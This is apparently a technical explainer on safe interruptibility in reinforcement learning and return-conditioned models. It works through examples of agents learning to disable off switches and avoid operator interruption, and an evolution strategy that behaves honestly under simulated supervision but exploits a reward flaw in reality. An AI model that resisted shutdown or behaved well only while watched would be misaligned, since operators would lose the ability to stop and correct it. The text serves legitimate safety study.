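# Safe interruptibility in off-policy learners and in return-conditioned sequence models

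## Interruptions during training and the two kinds of learner

Safe interruptibility is a property that some learning agents have and others lack. An agent has it if an operator can stop or override the agent during training without teaching it to avoid such interruptions or to bring them about. The idea dates from 2016, when Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, described a robot that works in a warehouse. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1, because the carrying matters more. It should therefore learn to go outside. But in that country it rains as often as not, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down quickly and bring it indoors, so that the trip earns nothing. A trip outside now earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half. That is 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting,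 and the robot learns to stay inside. (The figures work if one trip counts against one round of sorting. In the paper's diagram the walk outside takes a time step of its own, and per time step sorting would win even in dry weather.)

The person with the umbrella only meant to protect the robot, and the reward for carrying a box never changed. Orseau and Armstrong attribute the problem to the learner treating the interventions as part of the task, when it should treat them as external. They assume that the operator has designed a correct reward function, so only the effect of the interventions remains to be explained.

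A robot that stays indoors is merely less useful. A more worrying case is an agent that expects reward from the behaviour its operator keeps interrupting, and that eventually learns to disable the red button. Operators may press the button to stop a robot before it does something irreversible, to get it out of a delicate situation, or to use it for a task it never learned. If each press also trains the agent to resist interruption, the button becomes less reliable the more they use it.

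Interruptibility is now a stated aim for AI agents in general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the mechanism. That definition covers hardware, permissions and procedures as well as learning. Safe interruptibility is narrower and concerns only what the agent learns from being interrupted. It is also separate from how well an agent performs after it regains control. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) study that performance in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, where a pilot or a safety system briefly overrides a drone's learned navigation, and they find more collisions after the handover. Their drones have finished learning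 before the override, whereas the warehouse robot is still learning when it is interrupted.

### States, policies and values

A problem like the robot's is usually stated as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy gives the probability that the agent will choose each action in each state. An episode is one complete run, its return is the total reward collected, and the return-to-go at a given step is the reward still to come. Many authors discount later rewards, so that a reward counts for less the longer it takes to arrive. Discounting complicates the arithmetic and changes little in tasks of two or three steps, so the example below omits it.

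The action value is the return-to-go that an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and follows a given policy afterwards. An optimal policy picks the action with the highest value in every state, assuming it will keep choosing optimally.

Whether interruptions affect an action's value depends on what "afterwards" means. If it means what the robot's own policy would do outdoors, the robot carries a box in and the value of going outside is 1. If it means what actually happens outdoors, including shutdowns, the value is 0.5. Both are legitimate quantities, and a learner can estimate either.

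Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as an event in which the operator makes the agent follow another policy for one or more steps. A shutdown is then a period of following the policy "do nothing". At an interrupted step, the intended action is the one the agent's own policy chose, and the executed action is the one the environment received. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, formalize this distinction by adding one function to an ordinary Markov decision process. The function gives the probability of each executed action from the state and the agent's policy. Removing this function leaves the uninterrupted task, which is the decision problem as it would be if nobody ever overrode the agent.

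The behaviour policy is the policy that produced a set of recorded data. When an operator has interrupted the agent, the behaviour policy combines the agent's choices with the operator's, and it can differ considerably from what the agent would do alone.

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, distinguishes on-policy from off-policy methods. An on-policy learner, such as the textbook algorithm Sarsa, estimates the value of the policy it is following. An off-policy learner can estimate the value of one policy from data produced by another. The textbook example is Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Researchers originally wanted off-policy learning so that an agent could try actions that look bad, to find out whether they are, while learning the values of a policy that doesn't experiment. It also lets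 an agent learn from the records of a human expert or an older controller. Orseau and Armstrong saw that interruptions also make an agent's behaviour differ from the policy being evaluated. They proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, unless it is slightly modified.

### What the property requires

A safely interruptible agent learns the policy that is optimal if no further interruption occurs, however often an operator interrupted it during training. MIRI's *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Armstrong was a research associate, treats this property as one part of a larger aim called corrigibility. A corrigible agent is disposed to help its operators correct or replace it, and not to resist them. Safe interruptibility requires indifference to interventions in the agent's everyday behaviour,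 but does not require the agent to help.

Safe interruptibility has two parts, which usually go together. First, the policy that the agent ends up with does not depend on whether, where or how often the operator stepped in. Second, the agent should neither avoid nor seek interruptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) points out that if a shutdown fixes the return at zero, an agent gains by preventing the shutdown when it expects a positive return and by provoking it when it expects a negative one.

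Whether an agent's policy depends on interruptions is a separate question from whether the agent tries to avoid or provoke them. Suppose the button that disables the off switch lies on the shortest path to the goal. The optimal policy for the uninterrupted task then includes pressing the button, so an agent will learn to press it even if no operator ever interrupts. The agent disables the switch even though its policy is independent of the interruptions. Now suppose an agent copies the executed actions in its training data. If the operator halted the recorded agent on half of its trips through a corridor, the copy will halt there half the time even when no operator is present. Its policy depends on the interruptions, although it makes no effort to avoid or provoke them. A test that checks only whether an agent interferes with the off switch can therefore miss a failure of independence.

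A safely interruptible robot gives up some reward. While the rain and the shutdowns continue, it keeps walking outside and collects 0.5 per trip, when it could have collected 0.6 indoors. Orseau and Armstrong accept this loss because an agent that collects as much reward as possible despite the interruptions is the one that stays inside or goes for the button.

### Models that predict actions from returns

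Sarsa and Q-learning both estimate values by bootstrapping, which means they estimate the value of a step from their own estimate for the next state, without waiting to see which rewards follow. A newer family of methods estimates no values. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) labels each step of recorded episodes with the return that actually followed it, called the return-to-go, and trains a neural network by supervised learning to predict the action from the state, the return-to-go and the recent history. To use this return-conditioned model, one gives it a desired return, called the target return, and executes the action it predicts. Other models, reviewed in *DT-JEPA* (2026), condition on future states or other statistics of the episode. Outcome conditioning is the general term for choosing actions by their probability given that a stated outcome occurs. These models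 may not be off-policy in the sense that matters for interruptions, even though they learn from data that other policies produced, because the returns in that data are those of the behaviour policy and already include the effects of every interruption.

### The corridor example

We can compare the methods on a decision problem small enough to solve by hand, a simplification of the off-switch environment of Leike and colleagues. In that environment, an agent has to reach a goal on a grid by going through a narrow corridor. When it enters one cell of the corridor, there is a 50% chance that an interruption holds it there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but pressing it requires a longer walk. Leike and colleagues trained two deep-learning agents in this environment. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which is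 off-policy, did not, provided that its updates used the executed action.

The simplified version has a start, a corridor and an end. At the start the agent chooses between "go" and "disable, then go". "Go" gives a reward of 0 and takes the agent into the corridor with the off switch working. The agent's own policy always picks "forward" there, but with probability θ = 0.5 the operator replaces it with "halt". The episode ends with a return of 10 after "forward" and 0 after "halt". The agent cannot tell at the start whether it will be halted. "Disable, then go" gives a reward of −1 and takes the agent into the corridor with the switch disabled, so the operator cannot halt it and the return is always 10 − 1 = 9.

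The training data contain three kinds of episode. The agent disables the switch in 10% of episodes, leaves it alone and is halted in 45%, and leaves it alone and is not halted in the other 45%.

| Choice at the start | Executed action in the corridor | Return | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| go | forward | 10 | 45% |
| go | halt | 0 | 45% |
| disable, then go | forward | 9 | 10% |

The best choice at the start depends on which problem the agent is solving. The values below are derived from the set-up, not from a published experiment. In the uninterrupted task, "forward" always goes through, so "go" is worth 10 and "disable, then go" is worth 9. Disabling the switch only lowers the value by 1, so a safely interruptible agent leaves it alone. When interruptions are counted, "go" is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while "disable, then go" is still worth 9, so the agent does better by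 disabling the switch. For a general θ, "go" is worth 10 × (1 − θ), so disabling the switch is better whenever the operator interrupts more than one time in ten (θ > 0.1).

The returns alone do not determine which of these calculations is right. Suppose the same corridor had no operator but had a door that jammed on half of the agent's visits, and the agent could spend 1 at the start to have it repaired. The choices at the start, the returns and the frequencies would be the same as before, but 5 against 9 would now be the correct comparison, because the door is part of the task and the agent should account for it. The two cases differ in the action executed in the corridor. When the door jams, the agent executes "forward" and gets nothing, whereas when the operator steps in, the executed action is "halt", and "forward" still returns 10 every time it is executed. To treat an operator differently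 from a jammed door, a learner has to use that difference somewhere in its training.

Q-learning and a return-conditioned model can both train on the record in the table. Q-learning uses each step to estimate value, whereas the return-conditioned model treats each step as an example of what the agent did when a certain return followed. Which of them learns to choose "go", as in the uninterrupted task, and which learns to disable the switch?

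## Why Q-learning ignores interruptions

In the corridor example, Q-learning learns to choose "go" however often the operator halts it, as long as the operator lets it through on some visits. This happens because its update rule takes a maximum over the actions available at the next step. The maximum only helps if interruptions enter the training data in a particular way, so we first need a model of interruptions.

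### An interruption changes the action

Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions using three components. The initiation function, I, assigns each situation a number between 0 and 1. For example, it can be 1 when a robot stands at the edge of a cliff or receives a signal from the operator's remote control, and 0 otherwise. During an interruption, the agent follows the interruption policy, π_INT, which might make it step back from the cliff or stop all motion. The parameter θ is an upper bound on the probability of interruption. At each step, an interruption starts with probability θ × I, independently of earlier steps.

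The scheme turns any policy π, called the base policy, into an interruptible policy INT(π). Its probability of executing action a in state s is

INT(π)(a | s) = θ·I(s)·π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a | s)

Where I is 0, the agent follows its own policy. In the corridor, π_INT always picks "halt", θ is 0.5, and I is 1 as long as the off switch works. The agent's own policy always picks "forward", so the formula gives each of the two actions a probability of one half.

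In Orseau and Armstrong's model, once somebody presses the button, the agent switches to π_INT with probability θ × I and otherwise carries on. A θ below 1 therefore means that the button sometimes fails. Orseau and Armstrong warn against reading θ as how often a person presses the button. The corridor example fits the model if the operator presses the button on every visit and half of the presses take effect.

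The 2016 framework treats θ and I as part of the agent, not its environment. In 2015, Armstrong had proposed correcting the rewards instead, by giving the agent a compensatory reward to cancel the bias from a single interruption. The framework leaves rewards and observations unchanged and replaces the action, so the record looks as if the agent had decided to halt. Every entry in that record is therefore correct evidence about the uninterrupted task, and a learner can distinguish an operator's interruption from an obstacle such as a jammed door.

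Programmers have to take some care that the agent updates on the executed action and not the intended one. Leike and colleagues had to change their Rainbow implementation slightly so that it updated on "up", the executed action, instead of "left".

In an informal experiment, Richard Möhn trained Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that spreads each update over earlier steps, to balance a pole on a moving cart. In one condition, he interrupted the run whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units to the right. The cart's average position shifted left under both algorithms, from −0.07 to −0.16 for Q-learning and from −0.06 to −0.12 for Sarsa(λ). Möhn had many doubts about his measurements and drew no firm conclusion. But even a clear shift in Q-learning would not have contradicted Orseau and Armstrong, because his interruption ended the episode with a reward of 0 instead of substituting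 another action. The learner therefore received no further reward after moving too far right, which lowered its estimate of the value of being on that side. Möhn listed switching to the 2016 paper's scheme as an idea for further work.

Deleting the interrupted episodes and training on the rest can also bias the agent. The post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example, which leaves discounting aside. An agent chooses between action b, which is worth 1/2, and action a, which is worth 1/3 on average, so b is better. Action a leads to a fork, and one branch gives a reward of 2/3. The operator interrupts the agent whenever it ends up on the other branch, and those episodes are deleted. In the remaining episodes, a always gives 2/3, so the agent learns to prefer a and more often reaches the place where the operator interrupts it. According to the post, the bias persists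 when the operator interrupts with a fixed probability close to 1, even though the agent then still visits every state infinitely often.

### What a safely interruptible agent converges to

The formal definition compares the base policy π with the optimal policy at each point in the interrupted agent's history. After INT(π) has run for t steps, including interruptions, the optimal policy would collect at least as much expected reward from that point as π would if nobody interrupted it again. The policy π is safely interruptible if the difference between these expected rewards goes to zero as t grows, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, with some sequence of values of θ that rises to 1.

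Both policies start from the same history, so the definition does not penalize the agent if an operator left it in a bad position. The requirement must hold for any I and any π_INT, even if the operator is careless or malicious. Orseau and Armstrong distinguish a strong version, in which the difference itself goes to zero, from a weak version, in which only its average over time does. They need the weak version for agents that never stop exploring.

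An operator can trivially satisfy the definition by training the agent without interruptions until it finds the optimal policy, and only then connecting the button. The theorems address the harder case, in which the agent keeps learning while people interrupt it.

The bound θ is there because too many interruptions keep an agent from learning the value of its own actions. In the corridor with θ = 1, the agent never executes "forward" while the switch works, so its estimate for that action stays at the initial value the programmer chose. That value, rather than the task, then determines whether the agent disables the switch. If it is 0, Q-learning values "forward" at 0 and "disable, then forward" at 9, so the agent disables the switch. If it is 20, the agent leaves the switch alone.

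With θ fixed at 0.5 this problem disappears, but the operator is left with a button that fails half the time, forever. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ rise towards 1 slowly enough that the agent can still explore. They consider an agent that picks a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise, where ε shrinks over time. In a state with m actions, the chance that the agent escapes interruption, explores and happens to pick one particular action is at least ε(1 − θ)/m on each visit. Let n be the number of visits so far, and set

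ε = c/√n  and  θ = 1 − c′/√n

for constants c and c′ between 0 and 1. The chance is then at least cc′/(mn). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, and it follows that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. If θ rose as 1 − 1/n instead, with ε unchanged, the terms would shrink like 1/n^1.5, their sum would be finite, and the argument would fail.

An agent can try every action infinitely often and still try some of them rarely. With c = c′ = 1 and two actions, θ reaches 0.99 after 10,000 visits. By then the bound guarantees about five exploratory tries of each action, and the next 990,000 visits add only about two more. This is the worst case, in which the operator presses the button at every opportunity and the interruption policy never picks the action in question. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi,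 Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) adapt these schedules to groups of agents and remark that a faster rise in θ may work in practice.

### The maximum in the Q-learning update

Q-learning keeps a table with one estimate, Q(s, a), for each action in each state. When the agent has executed a in state s, received the reward r and arrived in state s′, the algorithm changes one entry of the table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

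The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the target, which is the expression in square brackets. The discount factor γ is 1 in the corridor example.

An interruption could affect this update by changing the agent's action in s or its next action in s′. If the operator overrides the agent in s, the algorithm updates the entry for the action that was executed. The target is still correct for that entry, because the reward and the next state depend only on s and the executed action. If the operator overrides the agent in s′, however often, the target stays the same, because it uses the highest estimate among the available actions, regardless of which action follows.

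El Mhamdi and colleagues call an update of this kind a neutral learning rule. The update formula must not contain θ, and the data it uses must not depend on θ given the state, the executed action and the current table. Q-learning uses the data s, a, r and s′ and meets both conditions, so interruptions can change only which entries it updates and how often.

Theorem 14 states that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and its proof has two steps. The first applies an older convergence theorem for Q-learning in finite processes with bounded rewards. If the learning rates have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, and the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often, the estimates converge with probability 1 to the optimal values, whatever policy produced the data. Interruptions could keep the agent from executing every action infinitely often, but the schedules for ε and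 θ ensure that it still does. In the second step, ε goes to zero, so the base policy nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate. Since the estimates are correct in the limit, the base policy approaches the optimal policy of the uninterrupted task.

Langlois and Everitt later extended the result from interruptions to any rule that modifies actions, including rules that depend on the agent's whole policy. Their one-line proof is that Q-learning converges to the solution of a set of equations that don't contain the function that modifies actions, so the solution is the same with or without it.

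The argument of El Mhamdi and colleagues is useful because it does not require the agent ever to reach an optimal policy. With a neutral rule, from the first step of training, the probability of each possible next table, given the current table, the state and the executed action, does not depend on θ. An agent that the operator often halts will still have many updates for "halt" and few for "forward", so its table can differ considerably from that of an undisturbed agent for a long time.

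### Sarsa and the value of being interrupted

Sarsa's update differs from Q-learning's in one term:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action the agent executed in s′. If the operator halted the agent there, a′ is "halt", and the low value of halting enters the estimate for the previous step. Averaged over many visits, the target weights the value of the interruption policy by θ × I(s′) and the value of the agent's own choice by 1 − θ × I(s′). Sarsa therefore learns the value of the interrupted policy, and by Theorem 15 it is not safely interruptible, even in the weak sense.

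The proof uses a process with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state s1, the agent can take action b, which earns 0.9 and leaves it in s1, or action a, which earns 1 and takes it to s2. In s2, action a earns 1 and action b earns 0. Interruptions occur only in s2 and force the agent to take b.

Without interruptions, the agent should always take a, for a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Now suppose that θ is at least 0.5. An agent that takes a in s1 gets 1 immediately. At the second step it gets 1 with probability at most one half, which adds at most 0.25 after discounting. Earning 1 at every later step would add another 0.5, but the operator can interrupt those steps too, so the total is below 1.75. An agent that stays in s1 by always taking b is never interrupted and earns 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in s1, and however long it trains, its total from s1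 remains 0.2 below the 2 available without interruptions.

Sarsa has found what Orseau and Armstrong call the int-optimal policy, the one that earns the most while the interruptions continue. The robot that stays in the warehouse also follows an int-optimal policy.

The same difference between the two algorithms appears in a textbook example with no operator. An agent has to walk along the edge of a cliff to reach a goal, and it takes a random action in, for example, one step out of five. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi et al., 2018) recalls that Q-learning walks close to the edge and falls off more often during training, because it estimates the value of each action as if it will act perfectly from the next step on. Sarsa takes its own random steps into account and stays farther from the edge. If the cliff is replaced with a zone in which an operator interrupts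 the agent, the same caution makes Sarsa keep away from the operator, so it is unsuitable for interruption.

Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by changing one line. Their variant, Safe Sarsa, samples the a′ in the update from the agent's own policy in s′ instead of using the executed action, which the operator may have influenced. The average target then contains no θ, the estimates converge to those of an uninterrupted Sarsa agent, and Theorem 17 gives Safe Sarsa the same strong guarantee as Q-learning. Safe Sarsa achieves this without taking a maximum, and Langlois and Everitt conclude from cases like this that being off-policy is not the decisive feature.

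### Both algorithms in the corridor

The difference appears after two episodes. Suppose all estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent chooses "go" both times. In the first episode, the agent gets through and earns 10. Its estimate for "forward" in the corridor rises from 0 to 5, but its estimate for "go" stays at 0 because the algorithm updated it before the agent had learned anything about the corridor. In the second episode, the operator halts the agent, and it earns nothing.

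Under Q-learning, the target for "go" in the second episode is 0 + max(5, 0) = 5, so the estimate for "go" rises to 2.5 even though the operator halted the agent and the return was 0. Sarsa uses the estimate for "halt", which is 0, so the target is 0 + 0 = 0 and the estimate for "go" does not change.

After many episodes, once exploration has faded out, both algorithms have the same correct estimates for the corridor, 10 for "forward" and 0 for "halt". Sarsa's error arises one step earlier, at the start, when it combines these estimates into a value for "go". It averages them, weighted by how often each action followed, and gets 10(1 − θ). Q-learning takes the larger estimate, 10. With the switch disabled there is nothing to combine, and all the algorithms value "disable, then go" at 9. The values below are derived from the update rules, not from an experiment.

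| Algorithm | Value of "go" | Value of "disable, then go" | Learned choice at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 9 | "go", for every θ below 1 |
| Sarsa | 10(1 − θ) | 9 | "disable, then go" once θ exceeds 0.1 |
| Safe Sarsa | 10 | 9 | "go", for every θ below 1 |

With θ = 0.05, Sarsa values leaving the switch alone at 9.5 and using it at 9, so it leaves the switch alone, and an operator who tested it with rare interruptions would notice nothing wrong. But the definition requires the button's reliability, θ, to rise to 1, and once θ passes 0.1 Sarsa prefers to use the switch.

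### Where the guarantee stops

The theorems for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite process in which the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time. This excludes irreversible damage, and it also excludes a final shutdown, since an agent that never restarts can't reach any other state. Halting the agent in the corridor satisfies the assumption only because another episode follows. The guarantee therefore covers agents that people interrupt repeatedly and that keep learning in between.

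Orseau and Armstrong also go beyond finite processes, using an idealized agent due to Lattimore and Hutter. The agent goes through a list of all computable deterministic environments, acts optimally for the first one that fits its experience so far, and explores in occasional bursts. With slightly more frequent exploration and θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), it is safely interruptible in the weak sense (Theorem 18). The agent is uncomputable, so nobody could build it, and the result is mainly a counterexample to the worry that a sufficiently intelligent reward-maximizing agent must resist being switched off.

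The guarantee is also asymptotic, so the agent can behave badly before it converges. In the corridor example, suppose all estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. The operator halts the agent in two of the first four episodes, and the agent happens to disable the switch in the other two. Q-learning's estimates are then 0 for "go" and 1.75 for "disable, then go", and the agent will prefer to disable the switch until exploration has taken it through the corridor often enough. This does little harm here because the switch works again in the next episode. If the agent could disable the switch permanently, a single bad stretch early in training would be enough for it to do so, and the theorem would no longer apply.

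Other learning agents cause a different problem. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's car in front of Bob's. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, although Bob never interrupts it, because Adam's interruptions are part of its environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Q-learning agents which observe only their own actions can fail in this way even in a game with one state and two actions each. Agents that see everyone's actions do not have the problem. For agents that don't, it helps to tell all of them when any agent has been interrupted and to discard those steps. Discarding is harmless in their model because whether an interruption occurs does not depend on the outcome of the step. In the example of the deleted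 episodes, interruption depended on which branch the agent had reached.

The results of El Mhamdi and colleagues, like those of Orseau and Armstrong, apply to learners that store their values in tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues suspect that a neural network, which shares its parameters among all states, may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent into, but they leave that case to future work. Åslund and colleagues question the assumption that an operator can interrupt the agent wherever necessary. An agent that has stopped exploring may repeat the same harmful action indefinitely if faulty perception leads it to mistake a dangerous state for a safe one and the operator cannot interrupt it there.

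An operator does not always want indifference. Suppose the operator shuts the robot down every night at 2 a.m. for an hour, or announces an interruption in advance. The robot should accept the shutdown, but it should also put down the box it is carrying and leave its work in a state that can wait. Q-learning cannot learn to do this, because it estimates values as if the interruption will not come. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. They also leave open whether every learning algorithm can easily be made safely interruptible, and they name policy search, which adjusts a policy directly, as the doubtful case.

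## Which part of a learner makes it indifferent to interruption

Whether a learner is indifferent to interruption depends on how it estimates the rewards that lie beyond the next state, not on whether its data are off-policy. Q-learning is off-policy and ignores interruptions, while Sarsa is on-policy and does not. However, other on-policy learners can be indifferent to interruptions, and a learner that trains on off-policy data can learn to disable its off switch.

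### The gridworld experiments of 2017

The supposition comes from experiments in which Leike and colleagues tested A2C and Rainbow in their off-switch environment. The grid represents a warehouse where operators often have to turn the agent off in the corridor so that it does not collide with workers. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. An interrupted agent keeps losing points until the episode ends, so it finishes with about −100. The agent can prevent interruption by pressing a button, and it loses only a few points on the detour, which is a small loss compared with an even chance of finishing with about −100. Leike and colleagues also kept a safety score, hidden from the agent, that equals the return on episodes without an interruption. Pressing the button lowers this score by about 4 points.

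"AI Safety Gridworlds" reports results for A2C and Rainbow agents trained for 1 million steps with 20 random seeds each, leaving out the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. Only A2C learned to press the button that disables interruption. This fits the theory of Orseau and Armstrong, but the two agents differ in many ways, and the result alone cannot show which difference matters. For example, A2C adjusted its policy directly and used rewards from five steps for each update, whereas Rainbow learned action values from single stored steps.

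Another of their environments allows a cleaner comparison. The agent can collect a gold coin worth 50, and on the way it can drink a flask of whisky worth 5. Once it has drunk the whisky, it acts at random 90% of the time. These random moves replace the agent's intended actions, much as an operator's would. Rainbow drank the whisky with its usual Q-learning update but walked around the flask with a Sarsa update. It also quickly learned to avoid the whisky when its Q-learning target contained three real rewards instead of one. Leike and colleagues used one reward throughout to avoid this "partial on-policy behavior". Rainbow trains on stored, off-policy data in either case, yet changing the number of real rewards in the target changed how it responded to having its actions replaced.

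### Four ways to define the best policy

Langlois and Everitt explain such results with their function P_A, which gives the probability of each executed action. In the corridor example, P_A only describes an operator who halts the agent with probability θ. In general, it can depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do elsewhere, so it can describe a supervisor who examines a neural network's activations and lets the agent proceed only if they look acceptable. It also covers accidental changes, such as a damaged motor or a policy that lost precision when compressed to fit on small hardware.

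An agent can escape an override in two ways. It can steer the environment into states where overrides are rarer or reduce its reward less, for example by disabling an off switch. A learning algorithm that favours such policies has an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also change its policy so that it doesn't trigger the override in its current state, for example by making its network look harmless to the supervisor. An algorithm that favours this has an adversarial policy incentive.

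Langlois and Everitt locate both incentives in a causal diagram of the learning problem. The override and the policy both affect the reward, but an algorithm has a reason to adapt the policy to the override only if their causal paths meet before reaching the same reward. If the paths meet at the present action, the algorithm can gain by reshaping the policy. If they meet only after the policy has influenced the state, it can gain by steering the state.

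Whether an algorithm has these incentives depends on how it defines the best policy. The usual definitions agree in an ordinary decision process but differ once someone modifies the agent's actions.

Reward maximization means choosing the policy that earns the highest average return when the agent runs it. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variants of a policy and keeping what scores well, without estimating the value of individual actions. The scores include the effects of every override, so the winning policy is the best one with the overrides in place. This objective creates both incentives.

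Bellman optimality is the objective of Q-learning. Its equations do not contain P_A, so neither incentive can arise.

The remaining objectives replace the maximum with the value of the next action, and they differ in the same way as Safe Sarsa and Sarsa. Under the virtual policy value objective, the next action comes from the agent's own policy, so P_A is again absent and the solution is the optimal policy of the uninterrupted task. Under the empirical policy value objective, the next action is the one executed. The values are correct for an agent that will keep facing overrides, but the agent picks its present action as if nobody could override it. It therefore has an incentive to influence the state but not to change its policy.

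| Objective | Example | Learned policy depends on the override | Incentive to steer the state | Incentive to reshape the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | Yes | No |

The empirical objective sometimes has no solution. Langlois and Everitt give an example in which the override replaces action 3 only if the policy picks it with probability 1. At any lower probability, action 3 is worth more than 2 and every alternative is worth at most 2, so the agent should always pick action 3. But once it always does, the override takes effect and action 3 is worth −0.8.

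Virtual Sarsa, which has the same update as Safe Sarsa, is the main evidence against the idea that off-policy data makes a learner indifferent to interruption. It evaluates the agent's current policy, as an on-policy method should, but Langlois and Everitt prove that with enough exploration it converges to the same values as Q-learning.

Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa can train on exactly the same record of executed actions, yet only Virtual Sarsa is indifferent to interruption. They differ only in which next action enters the target. Virtual Sarsa arguably stops being on-policy when an operator steps in, because the executed actions no longer come from the policy it evaluates, but this doesn't explain why it is indifferent and Empirical Sarsa is not.

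### What the learners did in experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested one algorithm for each objective in an environment where the agent first chooses between a real task and a simulated one. It gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Honest work earns 2 in reality and 0 in simulation, while exploiting the flaw earns 3 in reality and 1 in simulation. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

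Each algorithm's 100 training runs, of 10 million steps each, all produced the same policy. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor stopped them whenever they reached reality. The rewards and the 10% rule give them an average return of 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. Empirical Sarsa accounted for the supervisor's interruptions and chose the simulation, but still exploited the flaw there, for an average return of 0.6. The evolution strategy learned to work honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Its average return is 2.7, compared with 1.8 for an agent that chooses the real task and is always honest.

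Langlois and Everitt compare the evolution strategy's policy to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well under supervision to reach a higher-stakes situation. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, because the supervisor keeps catching those agents, which reveals the flaw in the reward function. However, the evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more training data to find its policy.

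A smaller experiment isolates the incentive to reshape the policy by using only one state, so the agent cannot influence which state comes next. Three actions earn 1, 0 and −1, and the override tends to execute actions that the policy makes unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action and averaged a reward of −0.46. The evolution strategy chose the worst action 65% of the time, which made the override execute the best one more often, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them, divided its choices almost equally between the two better actions and averaged −0.54. It fits none of the four objectives, and Langlois and Everitt left an exact account of its behaviour to future work.

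In the off-switch gridworld, all ten final policies from Q-learning and from Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while all ten from Empirical Sarsa and from the evolution strategy disabled it. Langlois's code for the paper, *MAMDP Experiments*, uses a fixed learning rate because the usual shrinking rate made the agents extremely slow to learn how bad a permanent interruption is. The convergence theorems require a shrinking rate, so they do not strictly apply to this experiment. Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies, and its average probability of disabling the switch rose near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed rate.

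In the whisky environment, the algorithms that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and those that had disabled the switch avoided it. An algorithm that ignores modified actions does so whether the cause is an operator or the agent's own drunkenness. A designer can separate the two cases by recording the intended action after the whisky, so that Q-learning treats the random moves as part of the environment. According to Langlois and Everitt, this requires the modification in each state to depend only on that state and what the policy would do there.

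### How many recorded rewards the target contains

Q-learning's target contains one recorded reward and then relies on an estimate. Many practical versions include more. Leaving out discounting, the target of n-step Q-learning is

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + max Q(sₙ, a)

where sₙ is the state reached after n steps. With n = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning. If n is large enough to reach the end of the episode, no estimate remains and the target is the full return. The reward r₁ is as harmless here as in ordinary Q-learning, but each later reward depends on an action executed later, and the operator may have chosen that action.

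In the corridor example, the agent can reach the end in two steps. After "go", the two-step target is 0 + 10 if the operator lets the agent through and 0 + 0 if the operator halts it. The average is 10(1 − θ), or 5 with θ = 0.5, while "disable, then go" remains worth 9. A two-step Q-learner therefore disables the switch whenever θ exceeds 0.1, just as Sarsa does. This follows from the definition of the target, not from an experiment. The maximum in the target doesn't prevent the agent from disabling the switch, because it applies only after the step in which the operator acted.

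Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, derive how far such a target falls short of the value of the learned policy. Without discounting, the shortfall is

[Q(s₁, π(s₁)) − Q(s₁, a₁)] + … + [Q(sₙ₋₁, π(sₙ₋₁)) − Q(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)]

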